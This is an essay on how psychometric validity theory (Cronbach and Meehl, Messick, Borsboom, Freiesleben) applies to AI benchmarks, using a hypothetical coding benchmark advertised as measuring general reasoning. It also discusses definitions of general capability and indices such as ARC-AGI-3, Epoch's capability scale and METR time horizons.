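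The study of common sense by Gevers and Daelemans is a modest empirical test of the objection, since its eight tasks range from sarcasm to the order of events. The benchmarks mostly failed to predict how models would do on the tasks. Apart from False Beliefs and TRIP, only sarcasm had fairly consistent positive correlations with the benchmarks, and only under one of two scoring methods. For implied meanings, some of the correlations were negative. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places out of 23. Some of the task sets were small, one with 31 items, so a few of these failures may be due to chance. But all eight tasks used the same multiple-choice scoring as the benchmarks, which should have made prediction easier.

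A test can predict many unrelated criteria without measuring general capability if its designers built it with those criteria in mind. Suppose there are ten uncorrelated narrow abilities and no general capability. If each of ten criteria loads 0.8 on a different ability, a test that weights all ten abilities equally will correlate at 0.25 with each criterion and at 0.80 with their average. These correlations would look like strong evidence of general capability, but the test would have no correlation with an eleventh criterion that depends only on an ability unrelated to those ten.

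## What a test must do beyond predicting

A hypothetical company sells a coding benchmark and advertises it as a measure of general reasoning. Across many AI systems, the benchmark's scores have an undisputed correlation of 0.8 with the share of fixes that maintainers later accept. But Test T in the two-ability model had the same validity coefficient and correlated at only 0.40 with general capability, so the company needs other evidence to support its claim. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what that evidence would be, and some have doubted that there could be any.

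### The case for stopping at prediction

The psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote in 1950 that one can validate a test objectively only as a measure of a specifically defined criterion, and that to claim it measures "anything over and above its criterion is pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl quote this passage to disagree with it. By Anastasi's standard, the company could report the 0.8 but would have to remove the words "general reasoning".

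So test publishers still have a lot to prove under this view. One advantage of it is that anyone with the data can check a validity coefficient, whereas two people who disagree about whether a benchmark measures reasoning may only be using the word differently. Anastasi also did not want psychologists to stop asking what explains the scores. Cronbach and Meehl report that she accepted that they could study whether a test measures some "general learning ability". If abilities turned out to be specific instead, she would count that as a discovery about behaviour, not a weakness of the tests.

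Some AI researchers hold a milder version of this view. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen's 2007 argument that the evidence a test needs depends on how it is used. If accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on college linear algebra questions, the Olympiad problems may be valid for making that prediction, even if nobody can say whether they measure mathematical reasoning or pattern recognition.

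Without some idea of what tests measure, every new pairing of a test and a job needs its own study. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a shortcut that Spiker and McCandless had proposed. If a new test predicts scores on an old one, researchers would apply the old test's known correlations to the new one. Cronbach and Meehl answer that this is safe only when the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own. That condition is strict. If a new coding benchmark correlates at 0.9 with an old one, and the old one correlates at 0.5 with success at bookkeeping, the new one's correlation with bookkeeping could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Even if the two benchmarks correlate at 0.99, the range is 0.37 to 0.62.

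### The counselor and the thermometer

Cronbach and Meehl reply that users can't wait for all those studies. Their example is a counselor who has to rely on a construct such as anxiety.

This shows only that the counselor needs a forecast, which doesn't justify making one. Calling the coding benchmark a reasoning test doesn't establish how its scores relate to handling insurance claims. If no one has measured that relation, Anastasi can say it is unknown.

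The way people actually extrapolate strengthens this reply. Cronbach and Meehl's best example is the Pd scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Its developers derived the scale from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, among professional actors, and among high-school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. High scores also predicted dropping out of school and which nurses their supervisors would describe as "not shy". The paper invites the reader to describe one criterion that covers both the hunters and the actors. A list of these groups alone would not have helped anyone predict the next one, but Cronbach and Meehl write that a clinician with even a superficial knowledge of the questionnaire could have guessed all of these results from a rough theory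 of the personality type.

When researchers asked experts which scale would be high among the careless hunters, the experts named Pd, a second scale, or both, so their prediction could be right in several ways. Cronbach and Meehl claim only slight support from that study. Still, the experts knew something that no single coefficient contains. Anyone who extends a list of criteria to an unlisted case relies on a guess about what the listed criteria have in common.

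A second example suggests how much evidence such a guess requires. The psychologist Edward Strong built an interest questionnaire on the theory that people will be satisfied in an occupation if they share the interests of those already happy in it. College students with high engineering scores were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. Cronbach and Meehl think this result gives little evidence about the other scales, because an interest in engineering may settle early and an interest in art late. However, they would trust an untested scale if thirty others had all behaved as the theory predicted.

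The test that predicted ten criteria did so because its designers had included the ten matching abilities, so its success gave no similar reason to trust it on an eleventh. Strong had one reason to expect every scale to work. The company with the coding benchmark is where Strong would have been with only the engineering result. It would need a theory of why solving its tasks involves general reasoning, and correct predictions from that theory in areas far from programming.

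Cronbach and Meehl's other reply is that a test can become more trusted than the criterion first used to support it. People originally judged temperature by touch. A column of mercury rose as things felt hotter, even though it does not look like a measure of hotness, and different observers agreed on its height. It also made other regularities more precise: samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, and people now trust the thermometer over touch when the two disagree.

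Anastasi could accept most of this story by calling melting points and gas pressures further criteria, but she could not easily accept that touch, mercury and gas pressure all respond to one quantity, as physicists came to believe. That conclusion made the thermometer useful for things nobody had yet tried.

The Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first checked against teachers' opinions, is a less convincing example. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl, at least, trusted the test more than the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, they would first check for errors in the testing. If they found none, they would accept the score as a true measure of an important quality and look for whatever was spoiling the child's schoolwork or the teachers' judgement. But the scale had no counterpart to the kinetic theory, because there was no account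 of how intelligence produces correct answers. The test and the teachers could therefore have been assessing different qualities, so the example describes psychologists' habit of trusting the test as much as it justifies that habit.

Coding benchmarks have hardly begun to replace human judgement as the standard. When METR compared benchmark scores with acceptance rates, it treated the maintainers' judgement as the standard. For a benchmark to take over that role, it would have to explain facts that the maintainers' verdicts don't, such as which systems' fixes cause trouble a year later. To become the standard for general reasoning, it would have to do the same outside programming.

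### A place in a network of laws

According to Cronbach and Meehl, physicists had a well-developed *nomological network* for temperature, while psychologists lacked one for intelligence. A nomological network is an interlocking system of laws in which the construct occurs (*nomos* is Greek for law). The laws may relate observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, or constructs to other constructs. On this view, we say what anxiety is by stating the laws that involve it, and a test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores fit these laws.

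Researchers have not agreed on a network for general reasoning in AI systems, but a crude one is enough to apply the idea to the company's benchmark. Systems that reason better should get more software fixes accepted, argue legal cases better, plan better experiments, and lose less accuracy when a familiar problem is restated in unfamiliar terms. Among systems that reason equally well, a system's benchmark score should not depend much on how many library functions it can name from memory.

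The correlation of 0.8 confirms the first of these predictions, but a benchmark of pure programming knowledge would produce the same result. The predictions that distinguish the two interpretations are those about law and experiments, where a test of programming knowledge should fail, and the one about library functions, where there should be almost no correlation. A correlation can also be too high. Developers of intelligence tests choose items partly because older children do better on them, but Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an item that correlated at .95 with age in an elementary school, since bright younger children could then rarely outscore older ones.

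Experiments can also test a network. Cronbach and Meehl, drawing on the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, argue that a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises pupils' scores without improving their intellectual work at school. If both improve, the test is working as it should. The company could train a system on coding problems and see whether its legal arguments improve.

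Suppose the benchmark correlates at only 0.1 with skill at legal argument. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the benchmark doesn't measure general reasoning, the network wrongly connects reasoning with legal argument, or the study was badly designed. The company will probably prefer the second or third. It may revise the network, but it then has to test the revised version on fresh data, because otherwise it could defend any test by changing the theory to fit the results. Cronbach and Meehl write that until the evidence comes in, a test's users, here the company's customers, have no justification for basing final decisions on it.

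Customers may also reject the network itself. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the second may conclude from the same evidence that a test measures aggressiveness while the first concludes that it doesn't. A buyer who thinks reasoning includes common sense need not accept a validation that covers only deduction.

Even a successful validation gives only a range for how much of a test's variance reflects the construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's creativity example, the overlap with arithmetic knowledge left at most 84% of the test's reliable variance for creativity. The test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, which suggests a lower limit of 36%. They call this limit tentative because the test and the problem might share something other than creativity. The same problem of interpretation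 made T look like a measure of general capability.

### Validity as a property of interpretations

In the influential 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick built a wider theory on Cronbach and Meehl's idea that researchers validate inferences, not tests. Messick treated validity as a property of how people interpret a score and what they do because of it. The same benchmark can therefore support one interpretation of its scores but not another.

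Messick identifies two ways a test can fail. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores vary reliably for reasons unrelated to the construct. These factors can make a test harder for some people, as when poor readers lose marks on facts they know because a history exam uses difficult language. They can also make it easier, as when a musician is asked to sight-read a piece they already know well.

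Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on how the score is interpreted. Messick counts differences in reading skill as relevant and valid if the history exam is only supposed to predict success in a course that demands heavy reading, but they contaminate the score if it is supposed to show knowledge of history. In the two-ability model, someone who reads T as a measure of general capability has to count repair skill as construct-irrelevant variance, even though that skill accounts for most of T's accuracy in forecasting accepted fixes.

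The company's advertisement probably fails in both ways. Its benchmark leaves out reasoning about law, evidence and other people, and it rewards familiarity with particular programming languages. Renaming the construct could fix part of the problem. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematics, which is arguably irrelevant to "mathematical knowledge" but belongs to "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Similarly, knowledge of Python should not affect a measure of reasoning, but it belongs in a measure of programming ability.

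Messick's theory of validity also covers the social consequences of testing, and this has been its most disputed part. A bad outcome counts against the validity of an interpretation only when it results from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If a law firm buys a system because of its advertised high score and gets useless contract reviews because the test omitted skills the work requires, the harm comes from construct underrepresentation. If a high score leads a software firm to dismiss programmers, that may be bad, but it isn't evidence that the score misrepresents the system.

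Michael Kane, who worked in the same tradition, turned this approach into a procedure, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt for AI. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and computer vision researchers treated this as progress on image classification in general.

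The evidence supports part of that conclusion. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the dataset by the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their ranking. In another study, 16 models also kept nearly the same order on other image datasets. The scoring rule is harder to defend. The benchmark allows each photograph only one label, but roughly a fifth could reasonably have more, so a model gets five guesses. It gets full marks for labelling a miniature schnauzer correctly even if its other four guesses are tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

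The company could narrow its claim in the same way and advertise a ranking of systems by programming ability. If it still claims to measure general reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka require more than they did for ImageNet. A theory must explain the construct and its relations to other constructs, and the benchmark must sample the behaviour that the theory connects with the construct. For a claim about an unobserved ability, the interpretation-based approach therefore requires something like Cronbach and Meehl's network.

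### Existence and cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this whole tradition is mistaken. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their definition doesn't refer to interpretations, consequences or nomological networks.

Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives a longer version of the argument. It begins with a puzzling consequence of a strict reading of Cronbach and Meehl, which is that a test could measure attitudes to nuclear energy even if there were no attitudes, provided that its scores had the right correlations. Borsboom thinks that correlations cannot define measurement. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate almost perfectly, since both depend on the electrical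 discharge and its distance, but measuring the thunder is not measuring the lightning. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but bathroom scales do not measure height. Conversely, a metre stick measures a set of equally long rods perfectly well, although its readings in that set cannot correlate with anything.

Borsboom also doubts that psychology's networks can identify a construct. Suppose the theory says that intelligence goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, and an IQ test correlates at .5 with a knowledge test and at −.4 with months spent in prison. These results fit the theory well, but many other attributes would fit it too, including some that are obviously not intelligence. The crude network for general reasoning above has the same defect, because diligence in checking one's work might also produce more accepted fixes, better legal arguments and better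 experimental plans.

Under the causal definition, the claim in the company's advertisement is true only if AI systems differ in an attribute of general reasoning and those differences produce some of the differences in benchmark scores. If systems do not differ in such an attribute, no pattern of correlations can make the claim true. The test built from ten unrelated abilities predicted its criteria, but it would be invalid as a measure of general capability because there was no general capability in that example.

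If general capability does exist, though, the definition is easy to satisfy. In the two-ability model, G contributes to T, so if the loadings are causal, T meets both conditions even though G accounts for only 16% of its variance. Borsboom accepts that validity therefore has no degrees, and treats how well a test measures an attribute as a separate, technical question. But the definition also makes a written exam a valid test of eyesight if poor eyesight lowers the marks. A buyer who learns that the benchmark is "valid" in this sense still has to find out how much of the score general reasoning explains, which Cronbach and Meehl tried to estimate with their upper and lower limits.

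The causal view is more helpful as advice about research. Borsboom and colleagues want psychologists to spend less time relating an attribute to other attributes and more time studying how it affects test scores. The psychologist Susan Embretson had already separated these two kinds of work in 1983. *Construct representation* is the study of which mental processes, strategies and knowledge people's answers depend on. *Nomothetic span* is the pattern of correlations between the total score and outside variables.

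Messick lists ways to study construct representation, including asking people to think aloud, timing the parts of a task and building computer models of the solution. Such studies can change how a score is interpreted without adding any new correlation. Cronbach and Meehl mention that the Relative Movement Test, a US Navy aptitude test, turned out on inspection to involve both spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. They also point out that a low score on a mathematics test means something different if the students' errors show that they misread the questions.

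All of the company's evidence concerns nomothetic span. To study construct representation, it could check whether systems find a fault by working out what the code does or by recalling the published repair. It could rename the variables, remove hints from the problem report, or plant the same fault in a project written after the systems' training ended. If scores then fell sharply, recall would be the more likely explanation for the original results, even though the correlation of 0.8 was real. But knowing exactly how systems repair software would not show that the same processes help with a legal case, so neither of Embretson's two kinds of evidence can replace the other.

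### Which account suits language models

Freiesleben compares the three accounts for language models and prefers the network account. The objection to the causal account is that it demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have found internal mechanisms that matter for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but no comparable mechanism for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben would still attribute abilities to models, because people find that vocabulary useful for describing and predicting what models do. Freiesleben's objection to the interpretation-based account is that it explains how to defend an inference about reasoning but gives little help in saying what reasoning is.

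Freiesleben would therefore have researchers draw up the network before they write any benchmark, starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory puts narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, at the bottom, broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, in the middle, and a general factor at the top. A reasoning score would be a weighted average over several kinds of task. It should correlate positively with working memory and hardly at all with emotional intelligence. By this standard, the company has mistaken its benchmark of one task for a benchmark of an ability.

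Freiesleben admits that a theory of human minds may not apply to language models. The argument for starting with one is that customers will assume the human sense of "reasoning" anyway, so a technical definition should stay close to it until the data require a change. When theory and data conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them properly. That is reasonable for a badly made test, but if good tests kept contradicting the human theory, blaming the tests would protect the theory from the evidence.

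Borsboom complains that networks are too thin to identify anything. Freiesleben answers that this is a limitation of psychology's networks so far, not of the approach. Psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas anyone can run another benchmark on the same model. This is a good answer only if the added benchmarks could provide new kinds of evidence against the theory. If scores on nearly everything rise with model size, a hundred benchmarks will correlate positively, and the prediction that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated will fail whatever the tests measure. Researchers would have to compare models of similar size or state the correlations they expect after controlling for size. Freiesleben concedes that agreement between network and data would not prove a causal structure, and claims only that it would partly justify using the human vocabulary.

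Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, since the first concerns what measurement is and the second how to justify conclusions from it. Salaudeen and colleagues take a practical approach, in which the claim determines what evidence is needed. In their example, an AI system solves Olympiad problems accurately. This is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the techniques overlap. It is much weaker evidence that the system has reached expert human reasoning, which they think also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

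They ask whether a claim is about something directly observable or a construct, whether the benchmark measured that thing, and whether any intermediate step in the argument relies on a construct. For the coding benchmark, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Claim about a high-scoring system | What the claim concerns | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It will solve new tasks of the same kind | The outcome already measured | Good coverage of the field, and scores that hold up in other settings |
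| Maintainers will accept its fixes | A different observable outcome | The same, plus a correlation with acceptance |
| It will review contracts well because it reasons well | An observable outcome, by way of a construct | Evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning and that reasoning helps with contracts |
| It has general reasoning ability | A construct | High correlations with other tests of reasoning, low ones with tests of unrelated abilities, and tasks that cover the parts of reasoning |

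The company's 0.8 is the right evidence for the second row but very little evidence for the last two. Arguments of the third kind are easy to underestimate. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss someone who infers skill at medical diagnosis from a score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The inference goes from the score to scientific reasoning, then to medical reasoning, then to correct diagnoses, and each step needs support. They say that AI lacks a network that could supply this support. They also don't settle how much evidence is enough. Their sample assessment of GPQA grades each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and they describe the grades as subjective.

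It is often cheaper to give the system some contracts and have lawyers mark the results. Freiesleben counts the ease of running another test in favour of networks, but it also supports Anastasi's position, because a buyer of an AI system can measure many of the correlations that Cronbach and Meehl's counselor had to do without. The counselor's problem remains when nobody can specify the work in advance, or when a trial would be too dangerous or too slow. In those cases a forecast has to rely on a construct, and somebody has to say what the construct includes.

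## What "general capability" could mean for an AI system

Whether a predictive test fails as a measure depends on what it is supposed to measure. Test T counted as a poor measure of general capability because, in the two-ability model, general capability was a hidden variable, G, that excluded repair skill. Suppose a buyer instead uses the term to mean average success across a hundred kinds of software repair, each with the same loadings as Y. T correlates with that average at 0.89, so it measures general capability in that sense very well.

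In discussions of AI, "general capability" can mean at least four things: a single underlying cause of success on many tasks, average performance over a stated range of tasks, a profile of separate abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new tasks. A system that ranks above others in one of these senses can rank below them in another.

### A single underlying cause

In the causal sense, general capability is a common factor, G, that produces differences in success on many tasks. If G is the only common influence on the scores, then scores on different tasks should be uncorrelated among systems with the same G, which is testable in principle.

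A test measures general capability in this sense if its scores vary mainly because G varies. It doesn't have to include any particular task, just as a thermometer can contain mercury or gas.

Psychologists' g is the obvious model, although *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the literature on human tests. The AI researcher François Chollet does draw on that literature in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), using an old analogy to explain what a common factor would and wouldn't establish. Suppose researchers gave many people a sprint, a marathon, a swimming test, sit-ups and basketball throws. All the results would probably correlate, and factor analysis would produce a "physical g" that matched the everyday idea of fitness. But fitness seems to emerge from many interdependent factors, and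 doesn't reduce to any one of them, such as age or muscle mass.

Correlations among tasks aren't enough to establish a single cause. An intervention would provide better evidence. If a developer increases whatever is supposed to be G, the score on each task should rise in proportion to that task's loading on G, even on tasks the developer never trained the system to do.

### An average over a stated range of tasks

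General capability can also be a weighted average. Someone lists the tasks, decides what counts as success on each, fixes the conditions (such as time limits and tools) and chooses the weights. A system's capability is then:

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the system's success rate on a task, w is the task's weight, and the weights add up to 1. This definition involves no hidden quantity.

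A general capability that causes test scores is like temperature, while one composed of test scores is like a consumer price index. Temperature causes thermometer readings, so good thermometers in the same room should agree, and removing one doesn't change the temperature. A price index combines the prices of bread, rent, telephones and so on. If food and rent each have half the weight, and food rises 10% while rent stays the same, the index rises 5%. The prices don't need a common cause, and the index is still valid if some rise while others fall. But removing rent changes what the index measures.

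Whether general capability is an average or a common cause matters when a developer trains an AI system on a single task. Suppose training on tax forms, one of ten equally weighted kinds of work, raises a system's success rate on them from 50% to 70% and leaves the other nine rates unchanged. If general capability is the average of the ten rates, it has risen by two percentage points. If it is a common cause of performance on all ten, it hasn't changed, and the tax score has become a worse indicator of it.

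An average needs a stated range of tasks, because "all tasks" is not a usable one. *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats general intelligence as the ability that covers all cognitive tasks, but Chollet points to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Human ability also depends on the task. People find near-optimal short routes through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple computer rule when the goal is the longest route. Somebody has to choose which tasks count, and Chollet calls the value of one range over another "entirely subjective".

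If general capability means the average success rate over a chosen range of tasks, predictive and construct validity are nearly the same. Suppose the range contains 1,000 tasks and a benchmark consists of 100 of them, drawn at random. If a system passes 60 of the 100, its success rate on the whole range is within about nine points of 60%, with 95% confidence. A score that predicts the average this way also measures general capability as defined here. The remaining doubts are whether the benchmark samples the range fairly and whether the range includes what people assume it does.

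In the earlier example, a benchmark made up of 50 of a company's 100 office tasks correlated at 0.71 with the company's result, even though the agents had no general capability in the causal sense. If general capability instead means average success on those 100 tasks, the benchmark is a legitimate but incomplete measure of it.

If "general capability" means average success across a range of tasks, a benchmark can predict it without sampling that range. For example, a coding test might have tracked average success on office work for years because developers improved coding and everything else together. If a developer then trained a system on coding alone, its test score would rise much more than its average. An average also supports predictions about untried tasks only if they are of the kinds in the range, whereas a common cause of success across tasks, if there is one, would give some reason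 to expect success on other kinds too.

### A profile of separate abilities

An average can conceal almost everything a buyer wants to know. Here are the success rates of two imaginary systems on four equally weighted tasks:

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 90% | 60% |
| Contract review | 40% | 70% |
| Bookkeeping | 80% | 50% |
| Planning experiments | 30% | 60% |
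| Average | 60% | 60% |

The systems differ by 30 points on every task, but their averages are the same when the tasks are weighted equally, so by that measure they are equally capable. If software repair and bookkeeping each count twice as much as the other two tasks, A leads by 68% to 58%. Both results are correct because the two sets of weights define different averages.

If general capability is a profile, a system's capability is the whole list of its abilities. One system is more capable than another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, so two systems can't be ranked if each is better than the other at something. Measuring a profile requires separate tests of each ability, with evidence that tests of the same ability agree and that tests of different abilities agree less.

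A profile can still support a yes-or-no standard, such as scoring at least 50% on everything, which B meets and A doesn't. Another option is an average that penalises weak spots. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the four rates, gives A about 54% and B about 60%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) scores models under a series of averaging rules and treats general intelligence as consistent adequacy across domains. It argues that an extreme deficiency in one domain usually impairs a person's overall functioning. That seems right for an agent working alone, which may fail a whole job because it forgets the instructions. It is less convincing for a firm that can use A for repairs and B for contracts.

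A single cause would also be hard to reconcile with the table. If all four tasks loaded equally on G and nothing else affected the scores, one system would do at least as well as the other on all of them. Every 30-point difference in the table would have to come from narrow abilities or chance.

### Efficiency at learning new tasks

The four success rates also leave open how A and B came to have them. Perhaps A's developer gave it a million practice repairs, while B had never seen one. Chollet would count this as a reason to think B more intelligent, because developers can "buy" skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* instead defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how much the tasks required it to generalise. Each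 task contributes, roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this quantity over the range of tasks, weighting each task by how much people value it. Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts to learn, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. He expresses both as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of that program left to write, given the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

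Chollet illustrates that last term with a toy problem. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next point is −0.1, and its correct label is also true. The short rule gets this wrong. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, so the task required more than compressing past experience.

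Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, and the second has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5. If skill and value are both set at 1, the first scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.4/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.5. A benchmark that recorded only final skill would give both systems the same score.

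No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, so a practical test has to approximate the formula. Chollet's approach is the ARC-AGI series, whose earlier versions consist of visual puzzles. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The games assume only knowledge that people are thought to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and small numbers can be added.

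Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the benchmark's scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number first-time human players took. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

Scores rose very fast in 2026. The table gives verified results on the non-public games. These results come from Zeng and colleagues; *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests; and *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026). In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

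| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 are also close to the maximum. The winning entry in its competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

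By the test's own measure, the best systems now learn these games as efficiently as people do. It is less clear that they are as intelligent in Chollet's sense, because the test counts only actions inside the game. His formula also counts relevant prior knowledge and experience against a system, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and code. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. The games require only elementary knowledge, so most learned facts don't help, but a system could still have practiced on similar puzzles.

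The results also depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's threefold gain to retaining its reasoning and condensing long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it and plan with it. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to the model. A score therefore describes a model and its software together, which is compatible with Chollet's definition because that definition applies to whole systems.

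*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. This makes the objection harder to dismiss, because it seems unlikely that such a model could learn much else.

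Even a perfect test of learning efficiency might miss part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it. Chollet himself offers his definition, which is based on learning efficiency, as one useful definition among many. It may not be useful to a buyer who needs a system for one fixed job, such as bookkeeping. If the system now does that job perfectly, it meets the buyer's need even if it took a million examples to learn.

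### What the present scales assume

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%.

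Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability (C) and each benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (α), choosing the values that best reproduced the scores. Results from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one show how far apart the two are in difficulty. This makes it possible to compare a model tested only on the easy benchmark with one tested only on the hard one. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high effort, has 2.65. The published index uses the same approach with rescaled numbers.

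The equation treats a model's scores as having a single cause, since C is the only property of the model that affects its expected score on any benchmark. Ho and colleagues don't believe this is literally true, but wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors have a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

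It is therefore safer to treat the index as a composite. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. The split would hardly matter if C and chance alone produced the scores, but models also have particular strengths, so it would favour models that are good at that benchmark. The index leaves out price and speed, and its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover little of the work people pay for. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

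The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests models, is a weighted mean of scores on a chosen set of benchmarks. An average like this requires every model to take every test, but Epoch's method does not. Abilities that these benchmarks don't test don't count, and two systems as different as A and B can get the same score. When the company changes the benchmarks or weights, the index measures something different, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

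METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where a task's length is how long skilled people take to complete it. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a METR employee, recommends time horizons as the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

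This is mathematically close to Epoch's equation, but it uses the logarithm of human working time instead of an estimated difficulty. It assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems, and it summarises average success over a stated range of tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that revising the tasks highlighted how important it is to define that range. A four-hour horizon is no evidence about four hours of nursing or negotiation. Even within the range, it means only a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people four hours.

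The range also needs to contain tasks that models fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In November 2026, METR used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with METR's time horizon. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. On that line, a gain of about 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon. This agreement is limited evidence that the two scales measure the same thing, because newer models are better at nearly everything, for whatever reason, so any two reasonable scales would agree across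 several years of models.

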